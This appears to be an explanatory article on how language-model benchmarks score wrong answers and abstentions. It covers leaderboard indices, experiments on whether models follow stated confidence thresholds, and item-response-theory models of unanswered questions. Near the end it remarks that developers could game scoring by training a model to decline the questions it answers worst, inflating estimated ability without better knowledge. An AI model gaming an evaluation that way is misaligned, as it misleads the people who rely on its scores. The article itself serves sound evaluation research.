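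GPT-5.5 then took first place on accuracy, scoring 57% on Artificial Analysis's April leaderboard. The Decoder reports its hallucination rate as 86%, so it got about 37% of the questions wrong and its index was about 20. It was 2 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy and about 12 behind on the index. Their swap point is about 0.14, so GPT-5.5 was the better model only if a wrong answer did less than about 14% as much harm as a right answer did good.

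### A composite that can penalise a right answer

Artificial Analysis combines the same results differently in its best-known overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. That ranking uses accuracy and the hallucination rate separately instead of the Omniscience Index. Accuracy contributes up to 10 points out of 100, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. Carbon earns about 5.9 + 4.4 = 10.3 of these 15 points, and Fable earns about 6.8 + 1.6 = 8.4.

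This composite, too, can score a model that never answers above one that answers every question and gets fewer than half right. The first would have a hallucination rate of zero and earn 5 points, and the second would earn less.

A model near the top can lower its composite score by answering more questions correctly. Suppose Fable correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously left blank. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to the composite. But its wrong answers, still 22% of all questions, would make up 22/31 of the questions it didn't get right, up from 22/32. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 68.8% to 71.0%, subtracting 0.11 points, so the composite would fall slightly. The effect is tiny, and rounding in the published figures leaves some doubt about whether Fable has reached the point where it starts, but a fixed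 penalty for wrong answers could not produce it.

### Orderings that hold under every penalty

A model that gets more questions right and fewer wrong than another scores higher on accuracy, accuracy when attempting and the F-score, and does better under any penalty for wrong answers. In the February 2026 results under ordinary prompts, Gemini 3 Pro has this advantage over the other three models, though its error rate is only about 2 points below Claude's.

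The eight models from 2024 form 28 pairs, and in 11 of them one model has both higher accuracy and a lower error rate. For example, o1-preview beats GPT-4o on both measures, and GPT-4o beats both of the small OpenAI models. The other 17 pairs change order at some penalty for wrong answers. Two of the 11 orderings are uncertain. Claude 3 Sonnet's advantage over Haiku is within sampling error on both measures, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is clearly more accurate than Claude 3 Opus but has almost the same error rate.

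A model can give more right answers and fewer wrong ones than another model and still have a higher hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 51%, compared with 48% for Claude 3 Opus, even though Sonnet gave more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. Because Sonnet got more questions right, its wrong answers were divided by a smaller number.

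Fable gets more questions right than Carbon but also more wrong, so neither is better on both counts. Carbon may be better than Opus 5.5 on both. It makes fewer errors, but the top-three lists don't show whether its accuracy of about 59% is higher than Opus 5.5's at the same setting.

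## Does the attempt rate follow the stakes?

GPT-5 and Grok 4 abstained more when the prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers. They may have abstained when their confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty. But the prompt also mentioned abstaining, which might make a model abstain more whatever the penalty. To separate these explanations, a tester has to vary the penalty, keep the rest of the prompt the same and see whether the attempt rate changes.

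### What following a threshold implies

A model that follows a stated threshold answers when its estimated probability of being right is above the threshold, and abstains otherwise. If the stated threshold doesn't affect these estimates, the model can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, so its attempt rate can't rise as the threshold rises.

Model C, the calibrated model with ten questions, meets both conditions. At a threshold of 0.5 it answers the five questions where its confidence is highest, at 0.75 it answers the top three of those, and at 0.9 it answers only the top one. A model that answered five questions at 0.5 and three others at 0.75 would meet the first condition but not the second.

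Meeting both conditions doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold, because a model that answers everything also meets them. Moon lists three things a model needs to follow a threshold and gain from it. The model must treat abstaining as an available reply, compare the threshold with a probability of being right, and have a usable estimate of that probability.

### Frontier models at high thresholds

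Kalai and colleagues stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 in their SimpleQA prompts, and all four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds. A small test that stated penalties for wrong answers instead of credit for abstaining gave similar results. Attempt rates fell as the stakes rose, but not by enough to bring any score at 0.75 or 0.9 above zero.

The scores also put an upper limit on the models' accuracy when attempting. Multiplying a penalty score by 1 − t gives the attempt rate × (accuracy when attempting − t). Gemini 3 Pro scored −1.50 at a threshold of 0.9, so this product was −0.15. The attempt rate can't exceed 100%, so Gemini's accuracy when attempting was at least 0.15 below the threshold, or at most 75%. The table applies the same calculation to the scores that Moon quotes for all four models.

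| Model | Score at 0.75 | Accuracy when attempting | Score at 0.9 | Accuracy when attempting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | at most 74% | −1.50 | at most 75% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | at most 67% | −1.34 | at most 77% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | at most 71% | −1.19 | at most 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | at most 70% | −1.01 | at most 80% |

A calibrated model that answered only when it was more than 90% sure would be right on more than 90% of its attempts. These models were right on at most 80%. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. The models could also have had reasonable confidence but failed to apply the threshold, and total scores can't show which happened.

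Models can also abstain too often at low thresholds. Moon cites a result from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which gave GPT-4o SimpleQA questions with four options. Large models in that study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that applied the 10% threshold would have answered every question.

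### The line that offers "I abstain"

Moon designed an experiment to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of giving models the option to abstain. It used 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training), three from each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models were OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. For each model, one checkpoint was trained on example replies, one was trained further on preferences between replies, and one was the released version.

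The test had 1,000 short questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, with the PopQA questions spread evenly from obscure to popular subjects. The prompt used the wording from the frontier experiment, which instructed the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below a stated threshold and stated the credit for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored below zero, from −0.23 to −1.08 per question. These scores don't show that the checkpoints ignored the threshold, because they answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly when forced to answer.

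On 500 of the questions, Moon tested each threshold with and without one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained. The named models are the released versions, and the last two come from a smaller follow-up.

| Model | No rule | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, 0.5 | Line, 0.75 | Line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
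| Average of 12 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. It also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt stated no scoring rule. But with the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points, with changes in individual checkpoints ranging from −5.8 to +2.4 points. Without the line, the same increase in the threshold lowered average abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it.

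Four other models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points even though it could have risen much further. The 12 checkpoints had less room to change, because they already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold. Abstaining that often would be correct for a model that thought almost all its answers were more likely wrong than right. But the checkpoints' own confidence signal, once recalibrated, was above 0.5 on 46% of the questions, so they were much too cautious.

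Other changes of wording had large effects too. The table shows the average abstention of the 12 checkpoints under seven prompts. Six of the prompts state or imply a threshold of 0.75, and the other just permits "I don't know".

| Prompt | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Original rule plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, with no mention of points | 10% |
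| Original rule | 20% |
| A wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns 0 | 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The "I abstain" line both names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply. The first row suggests that the restriction isn't what raises abstention, because a request for brevity lowered abstention. Simply permitting "I don't know" worked better than most of the prompts that stated a threshold.

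### Decisions on the same question

A model can decline a question at one threshold but answer it at a higher one, and an average can hide this inconsistency. Moon checked for it under the original rule, with five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. On average, a checkpoint was inconsistent on 13.5% of the questions. The figure was 40% for the released OLMo 3, about 8% for the Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints, and under 3% for the OLMo 2 checkpoints.

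OLMo 2 answered about 95% of the questions at every threshold, which left little room for inconsistent decisions, so its low figure doesn't show that it followed the rule. Neither does the low rate on the prompts with the "I abstain" line, where at most 7.6% of decisions were inconsistent, because the checkpoints declined nearly every question and the check covered only three thresholds.

OLMo 3's 40% may also overstate how badly it handled thresholds, because many of its decisions seem to have been close. When Moon asked it 100 questions five times each, with some randomness in its replies, it made the same decision all five times on only 45. The main experiment had no such randomness, but a small change in the prompt could still change a close decision. Stating a higher threshold might also change the model's estimate of its chance of being right, in which case an inconsistent decision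 could still follow the rule.

### Telling the model how likely it is to be right

A model might ignore the threshold because it can't judge its own answers. To test this, Moon showed the model its own best guess for each of 50 questions, along with the probability that the guess was correct and the scoring rule, and asked whether to answer or abstain. With a stated probability of 80%, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9.

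Moon measured how much the model's probability of giving the answer falls between those two thresholds. He averaged the fall over stated chances of 60% to 85%, where the right decision changes, and subtracted the fall at 20%, 40% and 95%, where the right decision stays the same. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04.

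This measure is strict, because a model that switches from abstaining to answering around the right thresholds can still score 0.22 if it switches gradually, or 0.05 if it switches even more gradually. A more forgiving measure is the stated chance at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. For the released OLMo 3, that chance was 55% at a threshold of 0.5, 64% at 0.75 and 68% at 0.9, a rise of 13 points when it should have risen by 40. For Tulu 3, it fell as the threshold rose.

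Supplying the probability didn't completely remove the need for self-assessment. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability, while OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability. The Tulu 3 checkpoints scored 0.30 to 0.51 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when it contained a real one. They could apply a threshold to some extent, but did so much less when given a real question and answer.

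*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar gap in larger models. It gave six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions on medicine, science and general subjects. Each prompt stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one extreme case, right answers and refusals both scored zero and wrong answers lost a point, so a model had no reason to answer. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the hard science questions. When the prompt replaced the question with a pure gamble for the same points, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

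The models did better when Wu and colleagues split the task into three separate requests: answer the question, estimate confidence, then decide whether to submit the answer. On the science questions with a penalty of 8, GPT-4o scored −3.34 per question when the prompt didn't mention points, and only slightly better, −3.21, when a single request stated the penalty. Using three requests raised its score to −0.05. Across the six models, replacing the single request with three raised the average from −3.47 to −1.31, but listing the three steps in one prompt hardly helped.

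These results suggest that combining the steps causes part of the problem, and that a model able to weigh a gamble doesn't automatically use that ability when choosing whether to answer. But even with separate requests, every model would have scored higher at that penalty by refusing all the science questions. When the penalty for wrong answers was small, splitting the task lowered the average score slightly, because the models refused questions they should have attempted.

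### Penalties of up to 100 points

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested a wider range of penalties on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt gave a penalty between 0.1 and 100 points, with zero points for abstaining, and the models had to state a confidence level with their answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% confident, yet the models' abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose.

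The models' stated confidence didn't change much either. That is reasonable, since the penalty for an error doesn't affect whether an answer is right. This stability makes it less likely that the inconsistent decisions Moon reported came from thresholds changing the models' confidence, although Moon used different models and prompts.

At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's decisions about whether to answer agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored if a program had withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. They divided the scores by 1 plus the penalty to make them comparable across penalties. GPT-5-mini's score would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models would have improved, but overconfidence would have kept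 their scores below zero, which is what they would have scored by answering nothing.

The paper's claim that models "almost never abstain" seems too strong for GPT-5-mini. Its accuracy on these questions was probably below 27%, and at that accuracy it would have scored below −0.64 if it had answered all of them. Its actual score of −0.54 implies that it declined to answer a fair number. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that abstention barely changes with the penalty than the claim that it is near zero.

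The prompt may have encouraged answers, because it told models to "provide your best answer" and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This changed little, but the new version still asked for a best answer. Neither version gave the confidence threshold, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 means answering only when it is more than 91% confident. The prompts for the frontier models on SimpleQA stated the threshold, which may be why those models responded more to the stakes.

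### Paying the model to abstain

The form of the payoff can matter as well as its size. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt that combines a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome and five principles about honesty and evidence. In their main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to find out which answer it had withheld.

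The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| Prompt | Attempt rate | Share of attempts wrong | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 53.2% |
| Confidence, points and principles | 56% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 19.2% |

The effect of a one-sentence instruction to say "I don't know" varied by model. It made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its right answers. It lowered the attempt rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from almost 100% to 70%, and Llama 3 8B went from answering nearly every question to answering 0.2% of them.

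The longer prompt was better targeted, but it did not always beat a simple threshold on stated confidence. For GPT-5 mini, a threshold set to give the same attempt rate withheld 66.0% of wrong answers and 17.8% of right ones, slightly better than the longer prompt on both counts. The longer prompt did better than the threshold on the other two models.

Zong and colleagues also varied the points and found that the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect on the models' decisions. Moon describes the models as far more sensitive to this reward than to the penalty for errors. A model that weighed confidence against cost would respond to both. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns g, answering pays when

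p − L(1 − p) > g, or p > (L + g)/(1 + L)

A penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining gives a threshold of 75%, and so does a penalty of 1 with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining. A model that followed the formula would answer the same questions in both cases.

In Moon's own experiment, the threshold was the reward for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. He suggests the two results are consistent if models respond to whether abstaining earns anything, and much less to how much it earns. Their behavior would then be closer to reacting to wording than to weighing payoffs.

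### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a program withholds the low-confidence answers, as in selective prediction, raising the threshold can never raise the attempt rate. The table compares Moon's version of this method, which uses recalibrated P(True), with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. Each abstention earns credit equal to the threshold, and the table shows how far each score is above or below the score for never answering. The last column is the score if the model answered only the questions it would get right.

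| Threshold | Attempt rate, line | Attempt rate, outside threshold | Score, line | Score, outside threshold | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 0.5, where it scored higher on all 12 checkpoints. Most of the gain came from answering more questions rather than from choosing them better. At 0.75 the difference was within sampling error, and at 0.9 it would have disappeared if about three replies per checkpoint had been graded differently. Even at 0.5, the method achieved well under half of the best possible score.

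The recalibration also used answers from the same set of questions, which favours the outside threshold. Moon's recalibration on TriviaQA made the models answer too many PopQA questions, so the outside threshold scored 0.071 below the "I abstain" line at 0.75. With the two question sets swapped, it scored 0.104 above the line at 0.5.

Another option is to train the model to make this decision. Moon trained the released OLMo 3 on prompts that stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, with examples that gave an answer only when the model's recalibrated confidence was high enough. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a lower threshold that it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds did better. It answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and made inconsistent decisions on 0.1% of questions.

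This second version appears to meet the two conditions at the start of this section almost perfectly, but it learned to follow thresholds only in prompts much like those it was trained on. When the prompt began with "Keep your reply to a few words", its attempt rate at the 0.75 threshold rose from about 6% to 93% on the 500 questions used for that test. This was one training run on one small model, so other training methods might produce a more robust policy.

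### How much belongs to the model

Some differences between models persist when the prompt changes, while others reverse. OLMo 3 abstained more than Tulu 3 under all eight prompts in the first abstention table. But OLMo 2 abstained least of the four released models with no scoring rule, on 1% of questions, and most with the "I abstain" line added, on 81%. A tester who used only one of these prompts could conclude that OLMo 2 was either the most or the least likely of the four to attempt a question.

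An attempt rate therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and it can change from one test to another. A tester could use several wordings of the prompt and report the range of attempt rates. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold and which questions it answers, because a model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

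It is harder to tell how stable the attempt rate is across topics. GPT-5-mini attempted 37% of SimpleQA questions in the study by Kalai and colleagues and 97% of PopQA questions in the study by Zong and colleagues. SimpleQA is harder for it, and a model with a fixed confidence threshold should attempt fewer hard questions. But GPT-5-mini showed little caution on PopQA, where more than half of its attempts were wrong. The instructions and settings may also have differed between the studies, so isolating the effect of topic would require using the same prompt on both tests.

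The small models' results only partly apply to frontier models. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, none of the four released small models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. The frontier models did on the full SimpleQA. Larger models also responded more to the threshold in three of the model families that Moon tested with supplied probabilities. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on that measure and Phi-4 scored 0.31, far above the small models' 0.04, but both barely changed how often they abstained on real questions when the threshold rose.

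Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to be enough to make a model respond to the stakes. Two of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested were reasoning versions of open models, and their abstention rates also barely changed with the stakes. Size, training and the wording of the rule all differ between these studies, so any of them could explain the frontier models' better response. Running Moon's prompts on frontier models and comparing their decisions question by question would show whether they apply a threshold consistently or just abstain more when the stated number is higher.

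## Statistical models of unanswered questions

If a tester can't make a model guess, the only evidence of how many questions it could answer correctly is the published counts of right, wrong and unanswered questions. Statisticians would call this a missing-data problem, where the missing data are the answers the model would have given to the unanswered questions.

Accuracy and accuracy when attempting are common shortcuts for handling unanswered questions. The first counts them all as wrong, as if the model could not have answered any of them correctly. The second drops them, so using it to measure knowledge assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the questions it answered.

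Without either assumption, the counts still put limits on forced-answer accuracy, as with model B in the first section, whose missing answers could all have been wrong or all right:

accuracy ≤ forced-answer accuracy ≤ accuracy + unanswered share

In the test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA questions right and left 63.2% unanswered, so it would have scored between 16.0% and 79.2% if it had answered every question. The same range for o4-mini is 20.6% to 23.2%. Because o4-mini's range lies entirely inside GPT-5-mini's, we can't tell from these counts which model would have scored higher if both had answered every question.

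The limits assume that making a model guess doesn't change its other answers. When o4-mini had to guess, it got 20.2% right, slightly below its lower limit, so some of those answers must have changed.

The range narrows considerably under the mild assumption that a model would do no better on the questions it declines than on those it answers. The upper limit is then the model's accuracy when attempting, which is 43.5% for GPT-5-mini. Its measured forced-answer accuracy was 21.8%, about a fifth of the way from the lower limit of 16.0% to the upper limit. Claude Opus 4.5's was halfway between its limits, so no fixed point in the range gives a good estimate for every model.

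### Willingness to guess in people

Educational researchers try to narrow the range further by estimating how willing each person is to answer. This is useful only if people with the same knowledge differ in their willingness.

*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2012) tested this with 406 people and 20 history questions from practice tests for the SAT subject exams. They first took the test with the option to skip questions. They then accepted or declined 20 gambles with the same stakes as the test. Finally, they took the test again without the option to skip, and gave their confidence in each answer. Some participants lost a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, while others lost nothing. Each question had four options, so even with the penalty, a blind guess gained a sixteenth of a point on average.

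With no penalty, all but one person answered every question. With the penalty, men skipped an average of 1.57 questions and women 2.84. When everyone had to answer every question, men got an average of 12.71 right and women 11.94, so knowledge could explain some of the gap in skipping. But after controlling for whether a person got a question right in the forced round, Baldiga found that a woman was still more than twice as likely as a man to skip it.

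Men and women were about equally confident in their answers. Women were more averse to risk in the gambles, but according to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, this explains less than half of the gap in skipped questions. The number of questions skipped also varied widely among both men and women. In the version of the test that didn't mention the SAT, women skipped 1.7 more questions than men on average, while the standard deviation was 3.3 questions among men and 4.5 among women.

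The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, studied about 10,000 maths tests. Half the questions rewarded a blank, and the other half scored a blank the same as a wrong answer. Women left more blanks than men on the questions that rewarded blanks.

Wording also affects how many questions people skip. When the experimenter told participants that the questions came from SAT practice tests and converted their points to an SAT-style score, the average number of skipped questions fell from 2.87 to 1.62.

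### A model with two traits

Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, proposed a way to estimate ability when people leave questions blank for reasons related to it. Item response theory, the branch of statistics they used, predicts each answer from a trait of the person and the properties of the question. Their approach adds a second trait, the person's propensity to respond. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, gives a simple version with two equations:

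probability of attempting = Ψ(ξ − β)

probability of being right if attempted = Ψ(a(θ − b))

The symbols are:

- Ψ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50% and 1 becomes 73%.
- ξ is the person's propensity to respond.
- β is higher for questions that people tend to skip.
- θ is the person's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty.
- a sets how steeply the chance of being right rises with ability.

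The probability of a correct reply is the probability of attempting the question times the probability of being correct when attempting, just as accuracy is attempt rate times accuracy when attempting. If the statistical model is right, then on any given question the probability of attempting depends only on willingness, and the probability of being correct when attempting depends only on knowledge.

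The model fills in a blank using the second equation. It estimates the person's ability from the questions they answered, and the question's difficulty from the people who answered it. So someone who skips only hard questions doesn't get credit for them at the same rate as for easy ones.

The correlation between ability and propensity to respond determines how informative a blank is about ability. If the correlation is zero, the model gives the same ability estimates as ignoring blanks. If it is positive, people who skip a lot tend to know less, so the model lowers their estimated ability. In the data Robitzsch analysed, the median correlation across countries was 0.46. At that value, someone whose propensity to respond is one standard deviation below average has an expected ability 0.46 standard deviations below average, before the model uses any of their answers.

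In practice, the adjustment can be small. Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, applied the two-trait model to 2,616 Italian students who left 11.7% of answers blank on an international maths test. Although the correlation was strong, at about 0.6, the model's estimate of average ability was 0.15, close to the 0.17 obtained by ignoring the blanks. Counting blanks as wrong gave −0.05.

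### When people skip what they don't know

The two-trait model assumes that, given both traits and the question, whether a person attempts the question is independent of whether they would get it right. Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018), in *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, point out that this assumption contradicts the idea that people decide whether to skip by judging their chance of being right.

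Suppose a language model faces 100 equally hard questions and would get 40 right if it answered them all. It attempts 32 of those 40 and only 12 of the other 60, so it is right on 32 of 44 attempts, or 73%. Since the questions are equally hard, the independence assumption implies that it would also get about 73% of the remaining 56 right, but it would get only 8 right, or 14%. The error grows as the language model gets better at attempting only the questions it would answer correctly. If it attempted exactly those 40, the two-trait model would estimate that it could answer all 100 correctly.

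Pohl and Becker measured this error by simulating 3,000 people taking a 32-question test, repeating each case 500 times. The table shows the error in estimated average ability, in standard deviations, when 30% of the answers are missing.

| Answers that go missing | Blanks counted as wrong | Blanks ignored | Two-trait model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of right and 30% of wrong ones | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
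| 15% of right and 45% of wrong ones | −0.38 | +0.45 | +0.44 |
| No right and 60% of wrong ones | 0.00 | +0.96 | +0.93 |

None of the methods works in the middle of the three cases, which is probably the closest to how a language model behaves. The two-trait model hardly improves on ignoring the unanswered questions.

Pohl and Becker then tested whether a researcher could detect the problem. They generated new data from the two-trait model, using the values it had estimated in the last case. The simulated people in the new data had a true ability about 0.93 standard deviations higher, on average, than those in the original data. But the two-trait model fitted both sets about equally well, and Pohl and Becker found nothing in the results that a researcher could use to distinguish them.

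### Letting the hidden answer matter

An extension known as the Mislevy–Wu model drops the independence assumption by adding a term to the first equation:

probability of attempting = Ψ(ξ − β − δX)

X is 1 if the person would get the question right and 0 if not. If δ is zero, this is the original two-trait model. If δ is a large negative number, such as −10, people almost always attempt questions they would get right, so every blank is effectively a wrong answer. The extension therefore includes both treatments of blanks as special cases, and researchers can compare how well each fits.

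Robitzsch compared models of missing answers using the 2018 maths results from PISA, an international test of school students. The data covered 167,092 students in 45 countries and 70 questions, with 8.4% of answers missing in the average country. A model that counted blanks as wrong fitted better than the two-trait model in 35 countries. A model that estimated δ fitted best in 44 countries.

The effect of knowing the answer depended strongly on the type of question. When students had to write their own answer, the median δ was −2.61, so being able to answer correctly multiplied the odds of attempting the question by about 14. For multiple-choice questions, the median was −0.48, a factor of about 1.6. SimpleQA's questions are open-ended, so the larger effect is probably more relevant there, though students and language models may decide what to skip differently.

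These estimates are less certain than the fit suggests because nobody saw the missing answers. Comparing rival models is a more sensitive test than checking how well one of them fits, as Pohl and Becker did. But the comparison still relies on assumptions about the shape of the probability curves and the distribution of the traits.

Kreitchmann and colleagues propose a different model, in which people skip a question only when they don't know the answer. Whether they skip or guess then depends on their propensity to omit. This model fitted better than the two-trait one on multiple-choice questions from an international test of advanced maths and physics. Its ability scores also predicted students' results on questions that required a written answer slightly better.

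Countries whose students readily omitted maths questions also tended to have students who readily omitted physics questions, which is some evidence that willingness to answer carries over between subjects. The statistical model estimated this willingness less precisely for more able people, because someone who knows most of the answers rarely has to choose between guessing and skipping. A tester would therefore need hard questions to learn much about a capable language model's disposition to answer.

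Robitzsch doubts that testing agencies should choose a model by how well it fits the data. If blanks didn't count against students, a country could raise its results by telling them to skip whatever they didn't know. Ireland, whose students left relatively few blanks, ranked 15th with blanks counted as wrong and as low as 23rd under other treatments. By contrast, three researchers argued in *Science* that reported scores mix ability with test-taking behaviour and so treat countries unfairly. Language model developers could game the scoring in the same way as countries. Under the two-trait model, training a language model to decline the questions it answers worst would raise its estimated ability even if its knowledge did not improve.

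### Applying these models to language models

GPT-5-mini did far better on the questions it answered than on those it declined and was later forced to guess. This alone doesn't refute the independence assumption, because a question can be both easy to skip and hard to get right, which the two-trait model allows for through β and b. The assumption fails only if, among equally hard questions, a language model is also more likely to attempt the ones it would get right.

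*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides the most relevant evidence. It uses a logistic model that controls for question difficulty, and concludes that confidence drives abstention. GPT-4o's confidence also predicted well which of its answers were right, so attempting and being right must be linked question by question. The same analysis estimates the implicit confidence threshold around which the language model switches from abstaining to answering, and how sharply it switches. This threshold measures disposition to answer fairly directly, but only for multiple-choice questions under one prompt.

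The correlation between the traits is also harder to estimate for language models than for people. Researchers estimate it from large samples of people, such as the PISA data, which average 3,713 students per country. There are far fewer language models, many are closely related, and companies choose how cautious to make them. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku both got few SimpleQA questions right, but GPT-4o-mini attempted nearly all of them and Claude 3 Haiku only a quarter. A correlation estimated from such models would partly reflect which companies were in the sample. It could also change with the prompt, as abstention did in Moon's small models.

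Researchers already apply item response theory to language models, but mostly to analyse right and wrong answers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits three standard versions to tests in several languages, none with a trait for attempting a question. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines right-or-wrong results with the probabilities that models give to answers. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted a two-trait model to language models' abstentions, although a brief search could easily have missed one.

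### Data that could replace the assumptions

A tester can give a language model each question in a new conversation, with and without the option to abstain. Testers can rarely get comparable data from students. Baldiga's participants, for example, had already seen the questions when they had to answer them again. The model's forced answers supply the missing values of X, so researchers can estimate δ directly instead of inferring it from the shape of a curve.

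Asking a model the same question many times would show how often it is right when forced to answer and how often it attempts the question when free to abstain. Plotting attempt rate against forced-answer accuracy across questions would show how high that accuracy has to be before the model usually attempts a question. This wouldn't require estimating the model's ability or the questions' difficulty. It wouldn't fully capture the model's confidence on a particular attempt, which can differ from how often it is right.

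Varying the penalty would show whether ξ changes with it. If it does, a single value can't describe the model, and a tester would have to estimate ξ separately for each penalty and perhaps for each wording of the prompt.

A tester can estimate forced-answer accuracy by making the model answer a random sample of the questions it declined. Suppose GPT-5-mini had to guess on 200 randomly chosen SimpleQA questions it had declined, and got 9% right. If its other answers stayed the same, its estimated forced-answer accuracy would be about 22%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Without the sample, the possible range is 16.0% to 79.2%.
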